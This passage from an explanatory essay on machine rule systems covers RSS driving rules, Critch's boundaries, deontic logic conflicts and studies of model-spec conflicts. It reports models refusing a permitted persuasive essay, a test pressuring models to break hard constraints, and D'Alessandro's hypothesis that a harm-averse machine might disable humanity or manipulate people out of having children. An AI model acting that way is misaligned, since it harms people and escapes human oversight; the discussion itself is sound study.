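- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time;
- b is the least it must brake afterwards;
- c is the hardest the front car may brake.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is one second, and a, b and c are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². Before stopping, the rear car covers 20 + 1 + 60.5 = 81.5 metres and the front car covers 25, so the safe distance is 56.5 metres. The next table changes one figure at a time.

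| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| The rear car responds in half a second | 40.4 m |
| The rear car must brake at 6 m/s² or more | 36.3 m |
| The front car might stop instantly | 81.5 m |

If two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, the situation is dangerous, and each car must make a "proper response", which depends on how the danger arose. If one car came too close behind another, the rear car may accelerate by at most a during its response time, and must then brake by at least b until the distance is safe. If it has stopped, it must not start while the situation is dangerous. The front car must not brake harder than c. If the cars were side by side and drifted together, both must stop moving towards each other. A driver or car that fails to respond properly is responsible for any accident that follows.

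### Why no one crashes if everyone complies

The proof that these rules prevent collisions considers two cars at a time.

1. At the start the cars are not moving, and neither may set off into a dangerous situation.
2. While the distance is safe they can't collide, because cars must come dangerously close before they touch.
3. When the distance stops being safe, it is still just long enough for both to respond properly without touching.
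4. If the distance becomes safe again, the argument returns to step 2. If it doesn't, the cars stop, or stop approaching each other, before they touch.

With more than two cars, the duties may also conflict. In a queue, a driver may have to brake at 4 m/s² or more because of the car in front, and at 8 m/s² or less because of the car behind. Any rate from 4 to 8 satisfies both duties. If a regulator set the minimum above the maximum, the driver would have no lawful option.

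Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show how easily a well-meant extra duty could cause such a conflict. Suppose a driver also had to speed up slightly when someone approached fast from behind. If the car in front then braked, she would have to speed up and slow down at the same time. RSS avoids this because its basic duties towards other cars are limits on how a car may move, and a car can meet all of them by obeying the strictest. These limits resemble the prohibitions in the null-action proof, except that the safe act here is usually to brake at a controlled rate.

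Roads that cross or merge need priority rules as well. A driver on a side road must be able to stop before entering a main road, while a driver on the main road may drive normally. But priority doesn't entitle anyone to cause a crash. A driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if she has enough distance.

### When another driver breaks the rules

No set of rules can guarantee that a car will never be in an accident. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can't escape if they all steer into it. RSS therefore offers several narrower guarantees.

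- If all road users comply, there are no collisions.
- A car that complies is never responsible for a collision.
- On a single-lane road, a car that complies will not hit the car in front unless that car reverses or brakes harder than c.

In the example, a front car that braked at 10 m/s² would stop in 20 metres instead of 25. The rear car could then hit it, even from 56.5 metres behind. The rear car's passengers would be in a crash even though their car had broken no rules.

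RSS also contains a limited duty to prevent accidents. If another driver fails to respond properly, a car must look for an evasive manoeuvre that would avoid a collision and end the danger, assuming the other driver carries on as before. The manoeuvre is lawful only if the car still responds properly to everyone else, so a car may not swerve out of a reckless driver's path and into a cyclist. This ranks the ban on injury above the other of Asimov's two clauses. If no lawful manoeuvre exists, the car follows the basic rules and may be hit.

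When something blocks a driver's view, there may be no one to blame for a collision. Suppose a driver follows another car at a safe distance, and that car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The following driver can't stop in time and hits the stationary vehicle. This driver was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance too. The driver who swerved broke the rules but wasn't in the collision, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is unclear whether he can be blamed.

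### Later work on RSS

Other researchers have accepted the limits of the guarantee. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) agrees that no car can ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour. It describes the more modest aim of guaranteeing that a car won't cause a collision within the next second or two. *Vision Zero* (2019) applies a version of RSS to driver-assistance systems in human-driven cars, with the same condition that everyone must comply.

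*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, and points out that the line between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a society accepts. It also criticises the original rules for having no logical form, which makes it impossible to deduce their consequences, and formalises them in deontic logic.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to check part of the mathematics, and proved that the rules prevent collisions lengthwise, though not sideways. It also turned the model into Python code for simulations, so that failures there could reveal faults in the model.

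How well the rules work in traffic depends on the values chosen for quantities such as c. If c is too low, real drivers will brake harder than the rules assume. If it is very high, cars must treat every vehicle ahead as if it could stop dead, and traffic can't flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values. In 2022 the engineering body IEEE published standard 2846, which lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model must make about other road users. The standard doesn't set the values or require anyone to use RSS.

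A car may also break the rules without detecting the violation if its sensors measure a distance incorrectly. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, cites a version designed for uncertain perception and a study that calibrates the rules using records of ordinary driving.

### Critch's boundaries

Steiner and the designers of RSS both rely on someone to draw the boundaries, but the AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks many already exist. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) defines a boundary as a layer that separates a living system from its environment, physically or cognitively. His examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. He wants AI systems to respect the boundaries of human bodies, minds and institutions, but the idea applies to agents of any kind.

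Critch first uses boundaries to fill a gap in bargaining theory. Standard theories assume that each side has a fixed fallback, which is what it gets if talks fail. Suppose A and B can earn 100 coins by cooperating, each would have 20 without a deal, and they split the gain from cooperation equally. The gain is 60, so each ends up with 50. Now suppose A can credibly threaten to burn down B's workshop if talks fail, which would leave B with nothing. The gain from a deal is now 80, so the threat raises A's share to 20 + 40 = 60 and cuts B's to 40. A side's fallback is fixed only if something protects it, such as a wall or a shared rule that people may go home in peace.

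In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch gives a mathematical definition. He divides the world into a system's inside, its surroundings, and a boundary between them. The boundary has an active part, through which the system acts, and a passive part, through which it perceives. Infiltration is the flow of information from the surroundings to the inside or the active part that bypasses the passive part. At each moment it equals

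I(next inside and actions ; surroundings now | inside, actions and perceptions now),

where I is conditional mutual information. This measures how much the surroundings would help someone predict what the system does next if she already knew its inside, its actions and its perceptions. If infiltration is zero, the outside world affects the system only through what it perceives. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction.

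An agent can cross another's boundary without violating it. In Critch's example, two single-celled creatures, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. Alex doesn't violate Bailey's boundary as long as Bailey's own decision process keeps working and leads Bailey to open its membrane. This resembles waiving a right in Steiner's theory, but it doesn't require a legal system or even a mind that understands permission.

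Critch's definition therefore adds a way to detect boundaries by observation, before anyone has assigned property. He suspects that groups of living systems tend to develop rules for respecting boundaries because different observers can recognise boundaries more easily than preferences. He calls this speculation, though he thinks there is a theorem to prove.

But a boundary that exists may not be one that ought to exist. If a thief locks B's purse in his own house, the walls separate the purse from B. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbitrary coordination norms* notes that the definition is descriptive, since it rates a proposed boundary by how well it fits the data, and that the measured flows depend on where someone draws the boundary. Steiner can say that B still owns the purse, but Critch's measure can't establish that without an added rule about ownership.

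The definition also doesn't match the usual idea of harm. A lie reaches its victim through her ears, so it involves no infiltration if hearing is part of her passive boundary. Buying up all the food in a town involves no infiltration either, though people may starve. And in some situations, boundaries aren't possible. One reader of Critch's definition gives the example of two people locked in a tiny closet, who can't have any personal space but still need some way to get along.

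### When the line has already been crossed

Suppose A grabs B, and B can get free only by pushing A away. Critch's measure can register both acts as boundary crossings, but his two posts give no rule for responding to a crossing. A law based on boundaries would therefore still need a defence exception to let B push.

In a comment on the first post, Vladimir Nesov suggests that conflict could move through stages. If a bargain would violate one boundary, the parties move closer to conflict and try to bargain again behind tighter, less comfortable boundaries. Two states that fail to agree on a border might still agree not to bomb each other's cities. This could limit the damage, but it rewards the first violator, because the victim starts the next round of talks in a worse position.

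RSS has a similar weakness. If all drivers comply, they can share a road without knowing or trusting one another, even when they want the same gap. But a driver who cuts in recklessly gets the gap, because a complying driver must brake to avoid him if it is safe to. He is responsible only if there is a crash, which the other driver's braking usually prevents. Someone outside the system, such as a police officer, has to penalise cutting in.

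## What should a machine do when its rules still conflict?

Careful drafting prevents many conflicts between rules, but not all. For example, no one planned for a stop sign to stand in front of a military base where drivers are forbidden to stop. A driver there can use common sense or ask a police officer. A machine that reasons by formal logic may go badly wrong, because in the standard logic of obligation a single pair of conflicting duties implies that every act is a duty.

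### How one conflict spreads

Suppose a robot's rules require it both to attack and not to attack. Let O mean "it is obligatory that", p be "the robot attacks", and q be any statement, such as "the robot burns down the library". Wright sets out the derivation.

1. O(p), by one rule.
2. O(not-p), by the other rule.
3. O(p and not-p), because if two things are each obligatory, it is obligatory to do both. Logicians call this principle aggregation.
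4. If p and not-p, then q, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction.
5. If O(p and not-p), then O(q), because whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. This principle is called inheritance.
6. O(q), from 3 and 5.

The robot therefore ought to burn down the library, and by the same reasoning it ought not to. This result is called deontic explosion. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) call a logic conflict-tolerant if it prevents two opposed obligations from implying every obligation.

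Standard deontic logic also has an axiom, D, that whatever is obligatory is permitted. This axiom rules out opposed duties. Without it, the logic can describe a conflict, but the explosion remains, as *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) points out, because the derivation above doesn't use D.

Step 3 is open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* finds it odd that the standard logic treats two conflicting obligations as equivalent to one obligation to do the impossible. In an example from *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic* (2023), someone has promised Jones to meet him now and has promised Smith not to meet Jones now. Both promises are real, but the person never promised to both meet Jones and not meet him.

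The law in the numbered argument explodes in even fewer steps. On the usual definitions, it implies that an attack both is and is not permitted, and everything follows from that contradiction by step 4 alone. Weakening aggregation or inheritance therefore doesn't help. A logic for such a law has to either give up step 4 or follow von Wright in treating an express permission as more than the absence of a prohibition.

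### Logics that tolerate conflict

Step 4 is invalid in paraconsistent logics, so a contradiction no longer implies everything. Wright objects that most of these logics also block sensible inferences. Suppose Smith ought either to fight in a war or to do alternative service, and he ought not to fight. It seems to follow that he ought to do alternative service, but this inference relies on the rule that "f or a" and "not f" together imply "a", which most paraconsistent logics lack.

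Other logics restrict aggregation. In the simplest version, two duties combine only if the agent can fulfil both, so step 3 fails. Wright counts this among the logics that avoid the explosion, but the restriction doesn't prevent it if inheritance still holds. Suppose Smith ought to fight and ought not to fight. By inheritance, he ought to fight or rob a bank. He could rob a bank without fighting, so this duty combines with his duty not to fight, and it follows that he ought to rob a bank.

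A stricter version combines duties only if fulfilling both together is permissible. Smith's duty to fight implies a duty to fight or not rob a bank. This second duty forbids robbing a bank without fighting, so the inference fails. In *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*, Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte propose a logic that combines conflicting duties "as much as possible" and agrees with the standard logic when there is no conflict.

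A third approach restricts inheritance, so that a duty to do something extends to its consequences only if doing that thing is permitted. Wright tests this approach on a case from the legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón. One statute requires courts to punish anyone who intentionally kills, another forbids them to punish minors, and a minor has intentionally killed someone. Under restricted inheritance, the court ought to punish her and ought not to punish her, but it doesn't follow that the court ought to imprison her, even if punishment always means prison.

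That avoids the explosion, but the judge still doesn't know what to do. Wright thinks people should respond to a conflict by revising or ranking the rules, and that a logic that only works around the conflict misses the point of admitting there is one.

### Priorities and defaults

Ranking rules is the most familiar remedy. Lawyers often rank specific rules above general ones, and Arkin's governor ranks prohibitions above requirements to attack. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) builds the lawyers' preference into a logic, but if neither obligation overrides the other, the conflict still implies everything. In the case of the minor, neither statute is more specific, since some killers are adults and most minors have killed no one. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions a logic that ranks obligations by stringency, but two duties may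 be equally stringent.

Another approach is to use default rules, which hold unless something defeats them. If birds fly and Chilly is a bird, it is reasonable to conclude that Chilly flies. If we then learn that Chilly is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, we withdraw the conclusion. A logic that allows this is called non-monotonic. In classical logic, a new fact can add conclusions but never remove one.

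A default reasoner accepts only consistent sets of conclusions, so it can't derive arbitrary conclusions from a conflict. But there may be several such sets, called extensions. In the case of the minor, the court ought to punish her according to one extension and ought not to according to another. A sceptical reasoner accepts only the conclusions that all the extensions share. Here, the only one is that the killer is a minor. A credulous reasoner adopts a single extension.

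### Wright's proposal

Wright wants machines to be credulous in this sense, because she thinks Kant's demand for consistency applies to the law that authorities enforce, not to the statutes as written. A machine may therefore record conflicting statutes as they stand, but the rules it acts on must be consistent, precise and justifiable from the existing law. The sceptical answer doesn't meet this standard, because the minor will either be in prison or not, and without a ruling either treatment would be wrongful coercion.

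Wright's method is answer set programming, in which a solver lists every coherent set of conclusions that a program supports. Her program for this case starts from three facts: the defendant killed someone, she is a minor, and the court must act. It then has two statutes, each with a rule for making exceptions to it:

- Punish a killer, unless there is an exception to this statute.
- Make an exception to the first statute if the court acts and nothing shows that it should punish.
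- Do not punish a minor, unless there is an exception to this statute.
- Make an exception to the second statute if the court acts and nothing shows that it should not punish.

Here, "nothing shows" means that the program does not derive the statement, so the solver counts it as unproven. The solver finds the answer sets in these steps.

1. Guess a set of conclusions. Suppose the guess is the three facts, "punish" and "exception to the second statute".
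2. Delete every rule that the guess blocks. The second statute goes, because the guess makes an exception to it. So does the rule for making exceptions to the first statute, because the guess includes punishment.
3. Drop the "unless" and "nothing shows" conditions from the remaining rules, and derive everything that follows from them.
4. If the result is exactly the guess, the guess is an answer set. If not, try another.

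This guess passes the test. The program has three answer sets in all.

| Exception to the statute on killers? | Exception to the statute on minors? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes | punish |
| yes | no | do not punish |
| yes | yes | none |

Wright adds a constraint that every answer set must contain a ruling, which removes the last row. Each remaining set is consistent and shows which statute has to give way. Exactly one must then be adopted as the basis for later reasoning. If its ruling is to punish, for example, a duty to imprison follows.

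She treats self-defence in the same way. One law forbids murder, and another permits force by someone who has been attacked and has tried to retreat. If that person shoots the attacker dead, the program produces two answer sets, one in which the shooting is forbidden as an exception to the self-defence rule and one in which it is permitted as an exception to the murder rule. Criminal law settled long ago that such a shooting is permitted, so the programmer writes self-defence into the murder rule as an exception, and only the second answer set remains. The murder rule keeps its general "unless" clause so that courts can add other exceptions later, such as insanity.

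Wright (2022), in *Rightful Machines*, explains why designers shouldn't choose between answers according to their own ethics. In Kant's theory, people are equals, so no private person has the authority to decide another's disputed rights, and only public institutions can do so. She applies this to two well-known cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander could stop it by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. The law has already settled that he has a right not to be pushed, so a machine must respect that right even if its designers would rather save the five.

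In the other case, the driver can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. The driver owes each of the six a legal duty not to kill them, and these duties conflict. As a fallback, Wright suggests violating as few rights as possible, but thinks a public authority ought to specify the duties more precisely.

Her program lists the possible readings of the law without saying which to adopt, and a machine in the middle of a fight can't wait for a court. Designers can ask for rulings on foreseeable conflicts in advance. In other cases, a machine could be designed to do only what every reading permits. Wright's objection to scepticism is weaker here than in court, because a judge must either punish the minor or let her go, while a robot can often hold its fire when it's unclear whether it may shoot. This caution fails if one reading requires the robot to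 shoot to protect someone.

### When opponents recognise no common authority

Suppose A and B live under different states, and each state builds a machine by Wright's method. The machines may start with the same rules and facts and still adopt opposite readings, because each follows its own state's courts. Each machine may then treat the other as the aggressor without making a logical error, as in a mutual attack with two consistent verdicts.

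Kant holds that people without a common judge should establish a public authority, but this gives a machine no guidance until one exists. Wright also holds that a law has no authority if it violates fundamental rights. Each side can therefore refuse to recognise the other's courts by claiming that the other's laws are illegitimate, and there is no common judge to decide whether the refusal is justified.

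Opponents could still agree on an arbitrator for a narrow class of disputes, such as collisions between drones near a border. Alternatively, each machine could obey the prohibitions of both legal systems. If doing nothing breaks none of them, each machine can always comply with the combined list without a judge. But if only one state adopts this policy, it gives up tactics that its opponent keeps. The policy also can't resolve a conflict between duties to act.

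### Checking rules before use

Designers can look for conflicts before a machine has to face them. A direct method has four steps.

1. List the facts that can vary and the acts open to each agent.
2. Generate the possible situations.
3. In each situation, look for an act that breaks no rule, whatever the other agents do.
4. Report every situation in which some agent has no such act.

The search would immediately find a conflict in the mirror law, which tells each agent to do whatever the other does, if both agents have to choose at the same moment. One such case proves that a law can't always be obeyed, but finding none proves that it can only if the search covered every situation. For example, the search can't find the clash between stop signs and military bases if no one put military bases on the list of facts.

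The number of situations doubles with each yes-or-no fact, so 30 facts produce more than a billion. Wright's method has a similar problem, because combinations of exceptions multiply in the same way, and 20 exceptions give over a million. Good solvers skip most combinations, but some problems remain hard. To show that a law can always be obeyed, one must show that in every situation some act is lawful however the others respond. Computer scientists believe that no method can solve all problems of this form quickly.

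For some kinds of rules, no complete method of checking exists. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every set of statements about "all" and "some" objects, whether the set is consistent. Turing also proved that no procedure can predict, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Likewise, under a rule such as "never start a program that will at some point delete a needed file", no procedure can always tell which programs are forbidden. These results don't rule out checking a particular law, and a lawgiver can make checking possible by writing rules about a fixed list of agents, facts and acts.

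### Conflicts in written rules for language models

Developers of language models write most of their rules in ordinary English, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a constitution which tells a model to be helpful and harmless states a conflict "as though stating it resolves it". This criticism is fair if the constitution contains only those two principles. Longer documents also contain exceptions, examples and rankings, so they should be judged by how many conflicts remain once a model takes these into account.

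In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for such conflicts by observing how models behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They had three models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other, then added versions in which the user clearly favoured one value. After removing refusals and incomplete requests, they had more than 410,000 scenarios.

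Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the scenarios. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly in favour), and Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores. In a subset of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000, and most models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, while Gemini tended towards emotional depth and the OpenAI models and Grok towards efficiency.

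Three models then judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. The table shows how often a majority of the judges found a problem with all five answers.

| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | All five answers had a problem |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 5.1% |

The rate rose from 0.7% where the OpenAI models disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues examined examples and found both contradictions and gaps, though these percentages don't count either directly. In one contradiction, a user asks for information that might be dangerous but might also serve legitimate research. Answering breaks the safety rules, and refusing breaks the rule to "assume best intentions". In one gap, a user in danger asks how to build a weapon. Every model declined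 to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges had no basis in the Model Spec for preferring these more helpful answers.

All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec required them to present any point of view. These five bad answers don't prove that no good one existed, because a model could have complied by writing the essay. The judges also often disagreed with one another, with agreement of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

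*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by checking the text itself. The researchers divided the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules and grouped related rules with the same level of authority, because the document already sets which level wins in a conflict between levels. A language model then looked for two rules and a situation in which no response satisfies both. It had to describe the situation and explain why no exception or example in the document resolves the conflict.

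The method produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers accepted five. In one, a user asks the model to add comments to code that contains an error and to return only the code. One rule forbids changes the user didn't ask for, but another requires code to run. In another, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed into a program. The model must add no comment, but it must also point out false premises.

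In the fifth case, a user who has described putting her child at risk asks the model to say that she isn't a bad mother. One rule permits polite reassurance, and another forbids flattery. The model can satisfy both by not reassuring her, just as the holder of Hamblin's pass can stay out of the security areas, so the case is not a quandary by the standards used here. In the other four cases, at least one rule requires the model to do something, so the null-action proof doesn't apply.

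Context resolved most apparent conflicts. When Xie and colleagues asked the model for inconsistencies without requiring it to justify them in this way, it reported 221, and reviewers accepted three. But the stricter method can also miss conflicts, because it compares rules two at a time. Anyone can obey any two of the rules "attack from the north or the south", "do not attack from the north" and "do not attack from the south", but no one can obey all three. The 405 rules form about 82,000 pairs and 11 million groups of three.

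Language models also differ in how well they find conflicts. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), two models received a set of programming rules and a new rule that conflicted with one of the existing rules. Neither model found the conflict in five attempts. In an artificial test with 11 pairs of opposed rules, one model found nine and the other found five.

Removing every conflict wouldn't guarantee obedience. *BMMS* (2026) put models under pressure to break the hard constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec. The violation rate was 31.7% for OpenAI's own GPT-5.5, compared with 22.0% and 23.2% for two of Anthropic's Claude models.

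### Moral rebel agents

A robot on a rescue mission may have good reason to depart from its orders. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five ways of deciding when it should. In the simulation, a user tells a rescue vehicle to save one of five victims on a 20-by-20 grid. Each victim has a deadline, and the vehicle can carry two people. The vehicle also has a rule against entering any of five hazard zones, each four cells by four, placed at random on the grid.

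The agents all use the same planner but revise their plans for different reasons. Each ran through the same 1,000 scenarios twice, once with a time penalty for entering a hazard and once without. The table gives results without the penalty.

| Agent | Avoids hazards? | Makes detours to save others? | Assigned victim saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | 100% |
| Utilitarian | no | yes | 63.3% |
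| Deontic | yes | no | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | yes | only if it can still save the assigned victim | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent saved 1.54 victims on average, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, and neither ever entered a hazard. With the time penalty, the amoral agent saved the assigned victim in only 72.6% of scenarios, because its shortcuts through hazards used up time. The dutiful agent's rate barely changed, at 81.2%.

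In effect, the dutiful agent ranks its rules: avoid hazards, then save the assigned victim, then save others. In 189 of the 1,000 scenarios without a penalty, it failed to save a victim whom it could have saved by driving through a hazard, as the amoral agent's perfect score shows. Many of these victims were probably inside the hazard zones, which can cover up to a fifth of the grid. A designer who thinks saving a life matters more than avoiding hazards would rank rescue first. The simulation has no adversaries, and the vehicle can always obey the rule against hazards, so the simulation doesn't test what an agent should do when every act is forbidden.

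### Could rules against harm make a machine dangerous?

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro argues that a machine could follow a respectable set of rules against harm and still threaten humanity. Deontology judges acts by duties and not only by their consequences. Many moderate versions hold that reasons against harming people are much stronger than reasons for benefiting them. Building on work by the philosopher David Benatar, D'Alessandro derives a surprising conclusion from this principle.

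1. Creating a person causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. Harming is wrong unless the benefits are far greater than the harm.
4. The benefits of an ordinary life are not far greater than its harms.
5. So it is wrong to create people.

A machine that accepted this might refuse to help anyone have children. But suppose it expects people to use it to settle other planets, which would create vast numbers of new people. If its duty is to minimise the wrongs it will ever commit, it might disable humanity first. If it must not commit any wrong, even to prevent later ones, it could still try to persuade people to stop having children.

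One could reply that step 2 misdescribes what a law against harm forbids. If harm means making someone worse off than she would otherwise have been, creating her doesn't harm her, because otherwise she would not have existed. But this reply depends on that comparison, and D'Alessandro shows that other versions of deontology still lead to the argument's conclusion. For example, if it is wrong to impose serious harm on people without their consent, it may be wrong to create them, since no one can consent to being born.

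A lawgiver can also forbid certain acts outright, such as killing or sterilising people, rather than tell the machine to minimise its future wrongs. D'Alessandro considers adding strict safety rules that override all other duties, but doubts that the result would be coherent. It would be unclear what the machine should do if it could fulfil the duty against harm only by discouraging people from having children, and a safety rule forbade this. But if the safety rule ranks higher, the machine should obey it and leave the other duty unfulfilled. Risk is the harder problem because, as D'Alessandro points out, there is no widely accepted account of how to apply absolute prohibitions to risky acts.

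Neither reply rules out persuasion, since a machine could talk people out of having children without killing or sterilising anyone. To prevent this, a lawgiver would also have to ban manipulation. D’Alessandro doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between manipulation and honest argument when the machine is superhumanly persuasive.
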